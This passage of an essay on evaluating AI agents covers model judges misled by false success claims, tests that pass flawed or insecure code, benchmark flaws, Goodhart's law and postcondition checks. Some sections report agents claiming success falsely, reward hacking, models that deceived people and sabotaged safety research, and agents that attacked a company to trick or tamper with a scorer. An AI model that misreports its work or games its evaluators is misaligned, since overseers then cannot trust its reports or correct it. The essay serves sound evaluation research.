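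He measured the judges by AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher score than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect judge reaches 1. The best result under any prompt was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it could not see the agent's closing message. Giving it a checklist did not help, and neither did giving it the full task specification with the list of expected actions, which produced 0.63. Lack of information therefore can't explain the whole failure.

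Advani's explanation is that confident wording swayed the judges. On average, they scored runs that ended with an admission of failure 0.27 to 0.36 higher than runs that ended with a claim of success, regardless of the outcome. Judges are right to count an admission as evidence of failure, but a claim of success is much weaker evidence because true and false successes both contain one. Wording is only part of the problem, though, since removing the closing message raised Sonnet 4.5's own score from 0.58 to 0.64 and slightly lowered that of another judge, DeepSeek-R1.

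Advani reports that the best AUROC on AppWorld, where the judges saw only a list of calls, was 0.54, and concludes that judges took long, complex sequences of calls as a sign of completion. But all 200 runs in that sample had failed. The agents claimed success in half of them and admitted failure in the other half. A judge that correctly answered "not completed" every time, with the same confidence, would have scored 0.5. The test shows that the judges could not tell which agents had admitted failure, but it does not show whether they could recognize a failed run.

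### Simple classifiers as a filter

Advani also trained simple classifiers on the frequency of words and word pairs in a record. On tau2-bench tasks that were not in the training data, they reached an AUROC of about 0.83. A version that used the names of calls reached 0.95 on AppWorld, but it too was given only failed runs. It distinguished failed runs with the status "success" from those with the status "fail", and an operator can read that status directly from the database.

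The 0.83 is more useful, since it comes from separating false successes from true ones. It could be circular, though, because every false success in the data contains one of Advani's phrases by definition, while a true success need not. A classifier could therefore do well just by detecting those phrases. Advani tested this on a random split of the data. Removing the 30 most informative words and phrases lowered the AUROC only from 0.940 to 0.939, and a classifier trained without the closing messages still reached 0.924. These checks make it unlikely that the phrases explain most of the result.

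A classifier also has to learn each domain separately. When Advani trained one on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, the AUROC was at most about 0.7. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised it to between 0.79 and 0.83.

For practical use, Advani asks what happens if a company has people review the most suspicious 10% of runs. The published figures for the classifier and the judge are hard to compare because they come from different mixes of runs. The link between them is

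share flagged × precision = prevalence × recall

where precision is the share of alarms that are correct, prevalence is the share of runs that are false successes, and recall is the share of false successes that the alarms catch. For the classifier this gives a prevalence of 0.10 × 0.50 / 0.72, or about 7%, which matches the full data. For the judge it gives 0.10 × 0.58 / 0.13, or about 45%, which matches the small balanced sample. The last row of the table converts the judge's results to a prevalence of 7%.

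| Reviewing 10% of runs | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 72% | 50% |
| Best judge, as published | 13% | 58% |
| Best judge, at 7% prevalence (approximate) | 16% | 11% |

After the conversion, the classifier still has much higher recall than the judge, but the judge's apparent lead in precision is gone. Half of the classifier's alarms are still false, so it is suitable for choosing which runs a person should check, but not for deciding the outcome.

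Advani is the study's only author. All five judges were released before 2026, so a newer judge might do better. A judge that can query the database would also have different evidence, but whether it has that access is a choice about how to design the check.

### Code that passes its tests

A test suite isn't affected by persuasive wording, because it runs the code or inspects the final state. In August 2025 METR, a research organization that measures the abilities of AI systems, examined how well passing tests indicates usable work. It gave an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. METR then ran the developers' tests, which the agent had not seen.

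The agent passed all the tests in 38% of runs, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR's staff read 15 of its pull requests, including four that had passed, and found none ready to merge. All four that had passed lacked adequate tests of their own, three had faulty or missing documentation, and one did not implement the core function correctly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a pull request that had passed, about a third of the time the original work took. This is a rough judgment about very few cases, made by people who don't maintain the projects.

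METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a larger study, addressed some of these objections. Four active maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 real bugs on which Bai and colleagues measured token use.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and accepted 68% of them. METR treats the rejections as noise in human review and divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the tests.

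Maintainers rejected some patches over style or the project's conventions, and others because they broke unrelated code or did not fix the reported problem. The maintainers had no automated tests or style checks, and METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI patches. But each agent had only one attempt, while a human developer normally revises a change after feedback. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of producing acceptable work. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is about a year old.

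A maintainer's verdict is also a proxy, since the reviewers turned down 32% of the human changes that had been merged. Whether a rejection for poor style means the task failed depends on who wanted the code. A project that has to maintain the code for ten years has good reason to refuse it, but someone who needs a script to work once may not care.

### Code that works and is insecure

Functional tests can miss faults that matter to almost every user. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) looked for security flaws in code that had passed such tests. They gave 150 tasks involving insecure code to seven agent frameworks, all running GPT-4o-mini, and obtained 1,030 usable traces. Automatic security checks flagged 252 patches that had passed the functional checks. The team read these patches and confirmed 170 as silent failures.

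In one task, a program built a system command from user-supplied text, so an attacker could insert commands. The agent's patch limited the length of the text and renamed some variables but still passed the text to the system. The tests used only harmless inputs, so the program gave the expected output and the patch passed.

In 82 of the 170 cases, the agent left out a necessary protection, as in this example. In 36 it added one that an attacker could get around, and in 52 the repair created a new weakness, such as a password written into the code. An incomplete protection can be worse than none if a later reviewer sees it and assumes the problem is fixed.

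Several of the frameworks include a reviewing agent, which acts as a model judge inside the system. In the confirmed cases, it rarely flagged the flaw. In one, a planning agent left out the requirement that users could open files only in a permitted folder, and the coding agent followed the plan. The reviewing agent, working from the same incomplete idea of the task, checked that the function was complete and approved it.

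The 170 cases are about 17% of the traces, but Bai and colleagues chose tasks to find many kinds of failure, so this is not an estimate of how often agents write insecure code. All seven frameworks used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the study can't separate the model's weaknesses from those of the frameworks. Its other results may not hold for newer models, but a test suite with only harmless inputs cannot detect this kind of flaw, whoever wrote the code.

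### Tests that reject correct work

Tests can also fail work that does what the task asked. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests insist on details that the task does not mention. One task asks a tool to read type hints in Python code. The tests import a function called *get_annotation*, so a solution that works but names its function differently fails before any test runs.
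- In 18.8%, the tests check additional features. One task describes a single error in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.
- The remaining 5.1% have other faults.

OpenAI chose problems that were difficult for its model, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It corresponds to 82 problems, which means that at least 16% of the full 500 are flawed. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, had earlier put the share of flawed problems at 5 to 10%. METR's maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 problems and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid patch. These numbers are partly compatible. A test that could reject a correct solution doesn't change the result if the agent's solution was wrong anyway, and with only 27 problems, the true rate could be several times higher than the one METR observed.

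Strict tests also favor models that have seen the answers. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks its reviewers considered almost impossible. The tests for one task require a parameter named *edit_only*, which the task description does not explicitly specify, and GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned the release that introduced it. A model that had never seen the project's later versions might have written an equally good solution and failed.

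OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. Human-supervised agents judged 200 of them broken, and a group of engineers judged 249 broken.

Some of these faults allow incorrect work to pass. The engineers judged that tests checking too little were the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the supervised agents' review. The best models pass 80.3% of the benchmark. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least about 10% of all tasks must be both broken and passed (80.3 + 30 − 100). A pass on such a task may mean that the tests missed an incomplete fix, or that the model happened to match a detail it had no basis to infer.

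OpenAI sells coding models and benefits if people blame the models' failures on the tests, but it has published examples that others can check. Its audits also weaken the case for its own results, since a score of 80% is weaker evidence when a third of the tasks are in doubt.

### Credit for giving up

Grading becomes harder when the right answer is that a task can't be done. WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, contains some impossible requests, and its original grading accepted the answer "N/A" for them. According to ServiceNow's *Handling of Unachievable Tasks*, which documents a corrected version called WebArena-Verified, agents could earn this credit after barely exploring the site. If 10 tasks in 100 are impossible, an agent that answers "N/A" to everything gets all 10 right and looks very good at recognizing impossible tasks, even though it also gave up on the 90 possible ones.

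WebArena-Verified requires the agent to give a specific reason, such as *NOT_FOUND_ERROR* or *PERMISSION_DENIED_ERROR*, and accepts only an exact match. ServiceNow argues that an agent guessing among *M* possible reasons will be right about once in *M* times. That assumes the agent guesses at random, but one that always chose the most common reason could do better without looking at anything.

The stricter rule may also reject some honest answers. An agent that finds a delete button disabled could reasonably report either that it lacks permission or that the site does not allow the action, but only one of these earns credit. The coding tests that require a specific function name have a similar problem. Reducing undeserved credit makes correct answers in an unexpected form more likely to fail, unless the task instructions explain how to choose between the codes.

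### Corrupt success

So far the problem has been a wrong verdict on the result. A check can also be right about the final state and still miss that the agent broke rules to reach it. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, studied such corrupt successes on tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. They counted a run as a full success only if it reached the required state and also met six conditions:

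- The agent's actions followed the company's policy.
- Its statements about the policy were correct.
- Its claims about its own actions matched its tool calls.
- The data it gave the customer matched what the tools had returned.
- It respected the customer's stated wishes.
- It answered every direct question.

If *U* is 1 when the run reaches the required state and 0 otherwise, and each *I* is 1 when the run meets that condition and 0 otherwise, the stricter score is

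U′ = U · I₁ · I₂ · I₃ · I₄ · I₅ · I₆

A single violation therefore reduces the score to zero. The table shows the percentage of runs that succeed under the original and the stricter score.

| Model | Retail, original | Retail, stricter | Airline, original | Airline, stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79 | 58 | 60 | 44 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61 | 27 | 48 | 30 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68 | 16 | 40 | 9 |

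Between 27% and 78% of the original successes were corrupt by this definition. In retail, Mistral-Large-3 ranked above Kimi-K2-Thinking on the original score but below it on the stricter one. GPT-5 succeeded in all four attempts on 58% of the retail tasks, but did so without a violation on only 24%.

A GPT-5 judge decided whether the runs met these conditions. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline cases that it had flagged as corrupt successes and confirmed about 94% of them, which seems hard to reconcile with Advani's results. But this check covered only flagged cases, so it does not show how many violations the judge missed, or whether it was lenient towards runs by GPT-5 itself. The tasks also differ. A statement that contradicts the written policy appears in the transcript, whereas a judge often has to recognize a false success by the absence of an action. The GPT-5 judge also had the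 policy and the correct result, though Advani's judges did little better when they had the specification.

The headline range includes other violations besides forbidden actions. In the airline cases, actions that broke the policy made up 35% of GPT-5's violations, 30% of Kimi's and 24% of Mistral's. Most of the other violations were false statements, such as an invented rule or a wrong refund amount. A few successes were accidents caused by the benchmark's simulated customer, which sometimes confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message. The agent therefore never carried out the action, and the final state happened to be the required one.

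### Is a broken rule a failed task?

Cao and colleagues treat any violation as disqualifying because good results elsewhere should not make up for one in a production system. This is clearly right for some rules. An airline that uses an agent to handle refunds wants it to refund customers who are entitled to them. If the agent skips the identity check and the caller happens to be the real customer, the database looks correct, but the airline has not got the service it wanted, because the agent could refund a thief in the same way.

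The stricter score treats every violation alike, a limitation Cao and colleagues acknowledge. A run in which the agent misquotes a baggage rule irrelevant to the request gets a zero, as does a run in which it makes an unauthorized payment or one in which it achieves nothing. An engineer who sees only U′ therefore can't tell an agent that is incapable of the work from one that does it carelessly, and the two need different repairs. Cao and colleagues suggest weighting violations by their risk.

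It seems better to record the outcome and any violations separately, and to count a violation as task failure only when the people the agent works for would have refused the result because of it. Suppose Ana's agent gets her onto the right flight by falsely telling the airline that a relative has died. The airline would have refused the change if it had known, so for the airline the task failed. Ana gets to her meeting, but she may well feel that the agent did not do what she asked, and she could lose her ticket home if the airline finds out. Now suppose the agent books the same flight honestly but then wrongly tells her that her fare always allows free changes. Her task succeeded, and the false statement is a separate fault that will cost her money only if she relies on it for her next trip.

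## What changes when the measure becomes the target

A proxy measure can be a poor guide to success even when nobody is trying to improve it. When the people-search service in the SilentProbe study ignored a badly formatted filter and returned status code 200, the code contained no information about the filter, and optimization had not caused that. Other proxies are good guides until people start to choose or train systems by them. Strictly, Goodhart's law covers only this second kind of failure. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as optimization causing the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse.

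An engineer can discover that a status code is uninformative by comparing old traces with what users got. This comparison can't rule out a Goodhart effect, because the old traces were recorded when nobody was trying to raise the measure.

### Where the law comes from

In the early 1970s, central banks began trying to control inflation by targeting the money supply, which seemed easier to manage. There are several ways to measure money, and each country tended to pick the measure that had so far shown the steadiest relationship with incomes and prices. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In a first-person account reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), the British economist Charles Goodhart recalls that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse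 once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. He describes this as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation.

Goodhart also points out that authorities who have announced a target want to show that they have met it, so they may tolerate manipulation by those they regulate. A manager who has promised the board 99% error-free runs has a similar motive to overlook the target's failure.

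The best-known wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which discusses audits of British universities. It is stronger than Goodhart's remark, which described a tendency, and it is false as a general rule. A company can target a measure and still learn a good deal from it. How much it learns depends on how the measure is connected to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways this connection can fail: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

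### Choosing by a noisy score

Suppose a team tests many versions of an agent and keeps the one with the highest share of error-free calls. Some versions score well because they are good, and others because the outside services happened to be reliable on the day of the test. The regressional variant describes this situation. The proxy *M* is the sum of true quality *Q* and noise *N*:

M = Q + N

Let *Q* and *N* be independent and normally distributed with the same variance, and let one unit be the standard deviation of quality. If a version scores two units above average, nothing in the score distinguishes quality from luck, so on average each accounts for half of the excess. The team should expect the version's quality to be one unit above average. More generally, for a score *m* units above average,

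E[Q | M = m] = m · σ_Q² / (σ_Q² + σ_N²)

where σ_Q² and σ_N² are the variances of quality and noise. If the noise had three times the variance of quality, a score two units above average would suggest only half a unit of quality.

Choosing by *M* still works here, because the version with the best score is probably better than average, though by less than its score suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant unavoidable for any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems for agents that are part of the world they act in, calls it the easiest to handle, since Bayes' rule can be used to correct the scores. This correction can change which version ranks first. Suppose version A scores 2.0 in a short test in which noise and quality have equal variance, and version B scores 1.5 in a longer test with a fifth of that noise variance. A's expected quality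 is 1.0 and B's is 1.25, so B is the better choice.

The formula is less reassuring when large errors are not rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that if extreme errors are sufficiently more common than extreme differences in quality, higher scores go with lower quality among the top scorers. Even a few large errors can waste a search. For example, with normal noise, the top scorer among 1,000 versions has an expected quality about 2.3 units above average. If ten of those versions have a logging fault that discards errors and adds ten units to their score, the winner will almost certainly be one of the ten. Its expected quality will be about 1.1 units above average, the same as if the team had tested only ten versions without the fault.

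### Extreme values, broken links and other people's goals

In the extremal variant, a relationship that holds for ordinary values fails for extreme ones. Suppose that among runs of 2,000 to 8,000 tokens, longer runs succeed more often, so a team picks the settings that make its agent write the most. Those settings produce 60,000 tokens per run, far outside the original data. Accuracy may have peaked long before that, as it did in the studies of reasoning length. Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency, because the true relationship is curved but looked linear in the range the team observed.

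A change in regime is a separate case, in which a different mechanism takes over. For example, a harness might delete the oldest messages, including the user's request, once a conversation exceeds the model's input limit. *Embedded Agency* notes that extremal failures are harder to anticipate than regressional ones because they involve a sharp change in behaviour. More data from ordinary runs would make the team's estimate more precise but wouldn't reveal the change.

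The causal variant occurs when someone changes the measure in a way that doesn't advance the goal. Error-free calls and satisfied users often go together because both depend on a healthy service. A developer can break that link by making the service catch every exception and return 200, which brings the error rate to zero without helping any user. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation and compare it to a teacher changing students' grades. The developer may mean well, for instance by trying to keep an app from crashing over a minor fault.

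Token counts can fail for a related reason. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studies optimization against a reward model, which scores answers in place of a human judge. In its hypothetical example, informative answers tend to be both longer and better. If the reward model learns to use length as a sign of quality, selecting by its score will produce longer answers that are no better.

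In the adversarial variant, someone else manipulates the measure for their own purposes, as the employees did when they had agents do pointless work to raise their token counts. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story about colonial India in which the authorities paid a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. A strong correlation between the measure and the goal in past data gives little protection, because the other party will look for whatever the measure leaves out.

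The variants often occur together. Ranking employees by token use also involves the regressional variant if some people reach the top only because their work involves long documents.

### Models trained against a score

Reinforcement learning scores many of a model's attempts and makes the behaviour in the high-scoring ones more likely, whether or not the designers wanted it. Researchers use the term *reward hacking* for cases where a model earns a high score without doing the intended task.

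In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* said that its models were not powerful enough to actively manipulate a proxy, and warned that its results might not hold for models that were. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models which had learned to cheat in coding environments also misbehaved in unrelated situations, for example by deceiving people and sabotaging safety research. Anthropic chose environments where it knew models could cheat, so the study doesn't show how often ordinary training has this result. In July 2026, agents in a security evaluation at OpenAI attacked the company Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarizes an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, reports that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked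 so that they could trick or tamper with it.

These findings make it risky to treat a scorer's errors as random noise. If an error raises the model's score, training can make the behaviour that triggers it more common, and the score then becomes less accurate as it rises.

### Prentice's criterion

Medical statisticians have long faced a version of this problem. A trial that waits for patients to die can take many years, so researchers often use a *surrogate endpoint*, such as blood pressure or tumour size, which they can measure sooner. This can lead to serious mistakes, as when regulators approved drugs that suppressed irregular heart rhythms because they wrongly believed the drugs would reduce deaths.

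Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict condition for using a surrogate. Once a researcher knows the surrogate, knowing which treatment the patient received should provide no further information about the outcome. Prentice wrote the condition for rates of death or disease over time. For a single yes-or-no outcome, with *x* the version of an agent, *S* the proxy and *Y* the success of the task, it becomes

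P(Y | S, x) = P(Y | S)

Prentice adds that the surrogate must carry some information about the outcome.

Let *S* record whether a run was clean, meaning free of errors. Let *p* be the share of clean runs, *a* the success rate among them, and *b* the success rate among the others. Under Prentice's criterion, *a* and *b* are the same for every version being compared, so the overall success rate is

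b + (a − b) · p

As long as *a* is greater than *b*, this rises whenever *p* rises, and the team can safely try to increase the share of clean runs.

The invented figures below show what can happen when the criterion fails. No unclean run succeeds in either version.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Clean runs | 900 (90%) | 980 (98%) |
| Successful tasks | 630 (63%) | 490 (49%) |
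| Success rate among clean runs | 70% | 50% |

The share of clean runs rises by eight percentage points while task success falls by 14. The criterion fails because a clean run succeeds 70% of the time in the old version and only 50% in the new one. At the old rate, the 80 extra clean runs would have added 56 successes, but the lower rate across all 980 clean runs eliminated 196, for a net loss of 140. A team could cause such a change by telling the agent to avoid calls that often return errors, which would reduce failed calls but leave more tasks unfinished.

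The problem appears only in a comparison of the two versions. In each version, clean runs succeed far more often than unclean ones, so an engineer who checked the new version alone might conclude that the measure was still sound.

For this reason, Prentice defines a surrogate relative to the treatments being compared. Blood pressure may be a suitable surrogate for heart disease when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but it is unlikely to suit a comparison of drugs that lower cholesterol, which work in a different way. Similarly, the share of clean runs might be suitable for comparing two ways of resending lost network requests, but it would be a poor basis for choosing between two prompts that change what the agent attempts.

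The definition of a surrogate can also have to meet conflicting requirements. Prentice considers whether the number of advanced breast cancers could stand in for deaths in trials of screening programmes. The definition of "advanced" must be broad enough that the cancers it leaves out carry almost no risk of death, but narrow enough that those it includes are equally deadly in screened and unscreened women.

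Engineers have a similar difficulty deciding which errors make a run unclean. If they count only crashes, many clean runs will contain smaller errors, and a new version may produce more of those. If they count every warning, many unclean runs will still succeed, and a new version may change how many do.

Molenberghs and colleagues (2002) note that Prentice's criteria are hard to verify and match his definition of a surrogate only for yes-or-no endpoints. Task success can be recorded as yes or no, but the criteria are still hard to verify for agents. Testing them requires the true outcomes for both versions of the agent, and once a team has those, it already knows which version is better. The test is useful only if the team can reuse the proxy for later changes of the same kind.

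### Scores that rise with the whole system

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer studied how to design collectives, systems in which many components, such as the routers in a network, each pursue their own score. In *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011), they call a collective *factored* if a change that raises a component's own score cannot lower the score of the whole system.

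The simplest way to achieve this is to give every component the score of the whole system. According to *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, this is often a poor choice in practice, because components learn slowly from such a score and someone has to collect and distribute it. In a large network, every router would need to know the entire network's throughput at every step. Components learn slowly because each one's contribution gets lost among the others. If the total is the sum of 100 independent contributions with equal variance, each component accounts for 1% of the variance.

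Wolpert and Tumer's alternative is the *wonderful life utility*, which compares the actual result with the result if the component "had never existed". For a component *k* and a global score *G*,

g_k = G(with k) − G(without k)

The last term doesn't depend on what *k* does, so any change by *k* alters its own score and the global score by the same amount. If the global score is a simple sum, the subtraction also removes the contributions of the other 99 components. Most systems aren't this simple, and *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* notes that in general no set of scores can be both factored and perfectly learnable for every component.

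In Ana's case, *G* would be 1 if she makes the meeting and 0 if she doesn't. Without the booking change, she misses it. A change to the flight that lands at 11 therefore scores 0, and a change to the one that lands at 7:40 scores 1, although both return the same status code. A factored score divides responsibility for the outcome among the components, but someone still has to measure that outcome, which here means knowing whether the new flight gets Ana to her meeting.

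Factoredness also doesn't guarantee that the components will reach the best arrangement. Suppose one component writes dates with the day first and another reads them that way, but fewer tasks would fail if both used month-first dates. If only one switches, the system breaks, so neither component can raise its score by changing alone.

### Learning local rewards with Optimas

Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025), in *Optimas*, try to learn suitable local scores for AI systems with several components, such as language models and search tools. Each component has a local reward, a number that a separate language model calculates from the component's input and output. The training data for a local reward come from three steps:

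1. Run the system up to the component and have it produce two different outputs for the same input.
2. Run the rest of the system several times from each output and average the final scores.
3. Label the output with the higher average as the better one.

The local reward learns to score the better output higher. The optimizer can then improve each component against its own reward, with fewer runs of the whole system. It can rewrite a prompt, retrain a model or change a setting, depending on the component.

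Improving any component can make the local rewards less accurate. The same output from an earlier component may then lead to a different final result, and later components may receive inputs unlike those in their training data. Optimas therefore updates the local rewards with a small amount of new data as the system changes. It also keeps a change only if the change raises the global score on a small validation set.

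Of two outputs from the same component, the one with the better expected final score received the higher local reward 78.0% of the time on average across five tasks, ranging from 65.3% for medical questions to 90.6% for writing code. GPT-4o, given 20 examples, picked the better output 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. Predicting which intermediate output will help the rest of the system seems to require experience with that system, not just general competence.

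Wu and colleagues report that Optimas achieves an average relative gain of 11.92% over the best competing method, with similar numbers of system runs. For two of the tasks, their table lists a stronger alternative than the one used to calculate that figure. Comparing Optimas with the best alternative for each task, including leaving the system unoptimized, gives an average gain of about 10.6%. Wu and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, Optimas reaches a point where no change to a single component would help. Changing several components together could still help, as in the case of the two date formats.

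The global score is itself a proxy. In one task, the system answered questions and was scored on how closely its words matched a reference answer, so unnecessary words lowered its score. The answer-writing component's local reward learned to favour short answers, and the optimized prompt limited their length. Wu and colleagues present this as evidence that people can interpret the learned local rewards. It also shows that local rewards favour what the global score favours. Even if the component's local reward were perfectly aligned with that score, a user who wanted an explanation could get a worse answer.

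### When more measures help

If one measure fails, a team can improve it or add others. Both remedies work well against random error. Suppose each measure equals quality plus noise, quality and noise have the same variance, and the team averages several measures. The table shows the expected quality of a version whose average score is two units above the norm. In the middle column, the noise is independent across measures, and in the last column, half of the noise variance is shared by all the measures.

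| Number of measures | Independent errors | Half of the noise variance shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.14 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 1.23 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 1.29 |
| Unlimited | 2.00 | 1.33 |

With half of the noise variance shared, an unlimited number of measures is worth no more than two independent ones.

The usual signals from an agent's run share many of their errors. If a service silently ignores a filter, the status code, the agent's report and a model judge that reads the trace can all indicate success. Asking the same judge five times would average out some of its inconsistency, but every answer would still depend on the same trace. Adding tests has a similar limit if they all reflect one person's misreading of the task. Querying the booking database or messaging Ana is more useful because either can give the right answer when the trace is misleading.

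When a team optimizes for several measures, the way it combines them also matters. If it averages five measures, a developer who raises one by ten units without improving the product raises the average by two units. A minimum standard for each measure would keep that gain from offsetting a poor result on another, but it would not stop a change that exploits something all five measures leave out. Manheim and Garrabrant use a single metric for simplicity and note that the dynamics are similar with several.

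Prentice suggests extending a surrogate with further measurements when a treatment affects the outcome by a route the original surrogate misses. In the two-version example, the team could add a check that the agent attempted every part of the request. Suppose that 720 of the old version's clean runs and 560 of the new version's pass this check, and that every run that fails it also fails the task. Then, in each version, 87.5% of the runs that pass both checks succeed (630 of 720 and 490 of 560). The two measures together meet Prentice's criterion, and the share of runs that pass both falls from 72% to 56%, in line with the fall in task success. The new check works because it covers the route by which this change lowered success. A later change could lower success by another route, for example by making the agent attempt every part of the request with the wrong dates.

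A team can also keep one measure out of the target and use it only for checking. It stays informative for longer, but rejecting versions that fail it is also a form of selection. For example, a useless change might have a 5% chance of looking like an improvement on a small validation set and passing. If the team reuses that set for years, its product will accumulate changes that happen to suit those tasks. Using new tasks for each comparison prevents this, but someone then has to find out how each new task turned out.

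## Checking the outcome in the world

Checking a task's outcome requires looking at what the task was supposed to change. One method is to write down, before the agent acts, what must be true afterwards, and then read the actual state from a source the agent does not control. The written statement is called a *postcondition*, a term from program verification. *StateMirror* (2026) explains that program verification checks that a program produces an output satisfying a postcondition Q whenever its input satisfies a precondition P. For a program that sorts a file, P might be that the file exists, and Q that the output has the same lines in alphabetical order.

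### A postcondition for Ana's flight

The easiest condition to check is that a booking exists in Ana's name. It is also useless, because she already had a booking for Wednesday, so the condition held before the agent did anything. A better postcondition compares the starting state *w₀* with the final state *w₁*:

C(w₀, w₁) = [arrival(w₁) < Tuesday 9:00] ∧ [refunded(w₁) = max(0, price(w₀) − price(w₁))]

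The symbol ∧ means "and". The second bracket requires the total refund to equal the drop in price, or zero if the new flight costs more. The table applies these conditions to three possible results, assuming that each new flight costs 50 euros less than the old one.

| Condition | Lands at 11, 50 euros refunded | Lands at 7:40, no refund | Lands at 7:40, 50 euros refunded |
|---|---|---|---|
| A booking exists | Pass | Pass | Pass |
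| It arrives before 9 a.m. on Tuesday | **Fail** | Pass | Pass |
| The refund equals the price difference | Pass | **Fail** | Pass |

A second refund would bring the total to 100 euros and fail the last condition. Someone has to record the old price before the agent acts, because the airline may overwrite it. Writing the whole condition in advance also keeps evaluators from deciding, after seeing a flight that lands at 11, that any Tuesday flight was acceptable.

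The postcondition is still a proxy for Ana's purpose. A flight landing at 8:50 satisfies it, but she would miss the start of the meeting. If the taxi takes 40 minutes, the limit should be 8:20 or earlier.

The source of the evidence matters as much as the condition. The airline's reservation record is good evidence, while the itinerary that the agent e-mailed to Ana only repeats the agent's own conclusion. *StateAct* (2026) applies this distinction to an agent that operates a computer. When the agent declares that it has finished, a separate checker starts with only the user's instruction and access to the machine. It does not receive the agent's messages, plan or reasons for stopping, so it is not exposed to the confident wording that misled Advani's model judges. The checker has to find the file or database that the instruction names, and it rejects evidence that appears only in a side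 file the agent made. After a rejection, the agent goes back to fix the gap, at most three times.

Only 3% of failures in Advani's telecom tasks were false successes, possibly because of independent access to the state. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) tested postcondition checks more directly, in 144 matched pairs of runs. The checks reduced incorrect final claims by 0.28 on the study's pooled score (95% interval 0.18 to 0.38). These claims included reports of failure when the requested state already held. The checks did not help a GPT model, apparently because it already reported cautiously.

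### Partial completion and delayed visibility

In August 2026, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, gave the method a formal definition for tool calls. They describe a call by the action *a*, the response *r*, the state *S* before it and the state *S′* after it. A tool is *atomic* if its response faithfully reports the change of state:

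r ≡ (S → S′)

Real services often break this rule. A response can get lost after the service has acted, a change can stay invisible for a while, or only part of an action can take effect. Another program can also change the state between the agent's last look and its action. Mansoor and colleagues therefore define success by a postcondition C(S′), which is 1 only if all expected effects of the action are fully and correctly present. For an agent that records an invoice as a row in a table, it is

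C(S′) = [row exists] ∧ [invoice number matches] ∧ [amount matches]

A weak verifier that checks only the first bracket will pass a row with no amount in it. In the paper's other task, the agent must activate a customer account and send exactly one welcome message, but the printed postcondition covers only the account's status and activation date, not the message. At the highest fault level, all 25 runs protected by the team's method counted as successes, although five contained a duplicated effect.

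A hasty verifier makes the opposite mistake and rejects finished work. Large databases often keep several copies of their data, and an update reaches some copies later than others. If a verifier reads an old copy just after the airline has moved Ana's booking, it will see her Wednesday flight, and a retry may cost her a second change fee. Mansoor and colleagues therefore allow the verdict *unknown* besides *true* and *false*. After a timeout, Ana's agent could use the verdicts like this:

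| The airline's records show | Verdict | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The right flight and the right refund | True | Stop |
| The old flight, one second after the request | Unknown | Wait and read again |
| The old flight, well after updates normally appear | False | Request the change again with the same key |
| The right flight and no refund, well after updates normally appear | False | Issue only the refund |

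How long a verifier should wait before deciding whether a change succeeded depends on how fast the service updates. Suppose 1,000 changes all succeed, but 5% are still invisible after one second and 0.1% after a minute. A verifier that decides after one second will wrongly reject 50 changes, while one that waits a minute will reject one.

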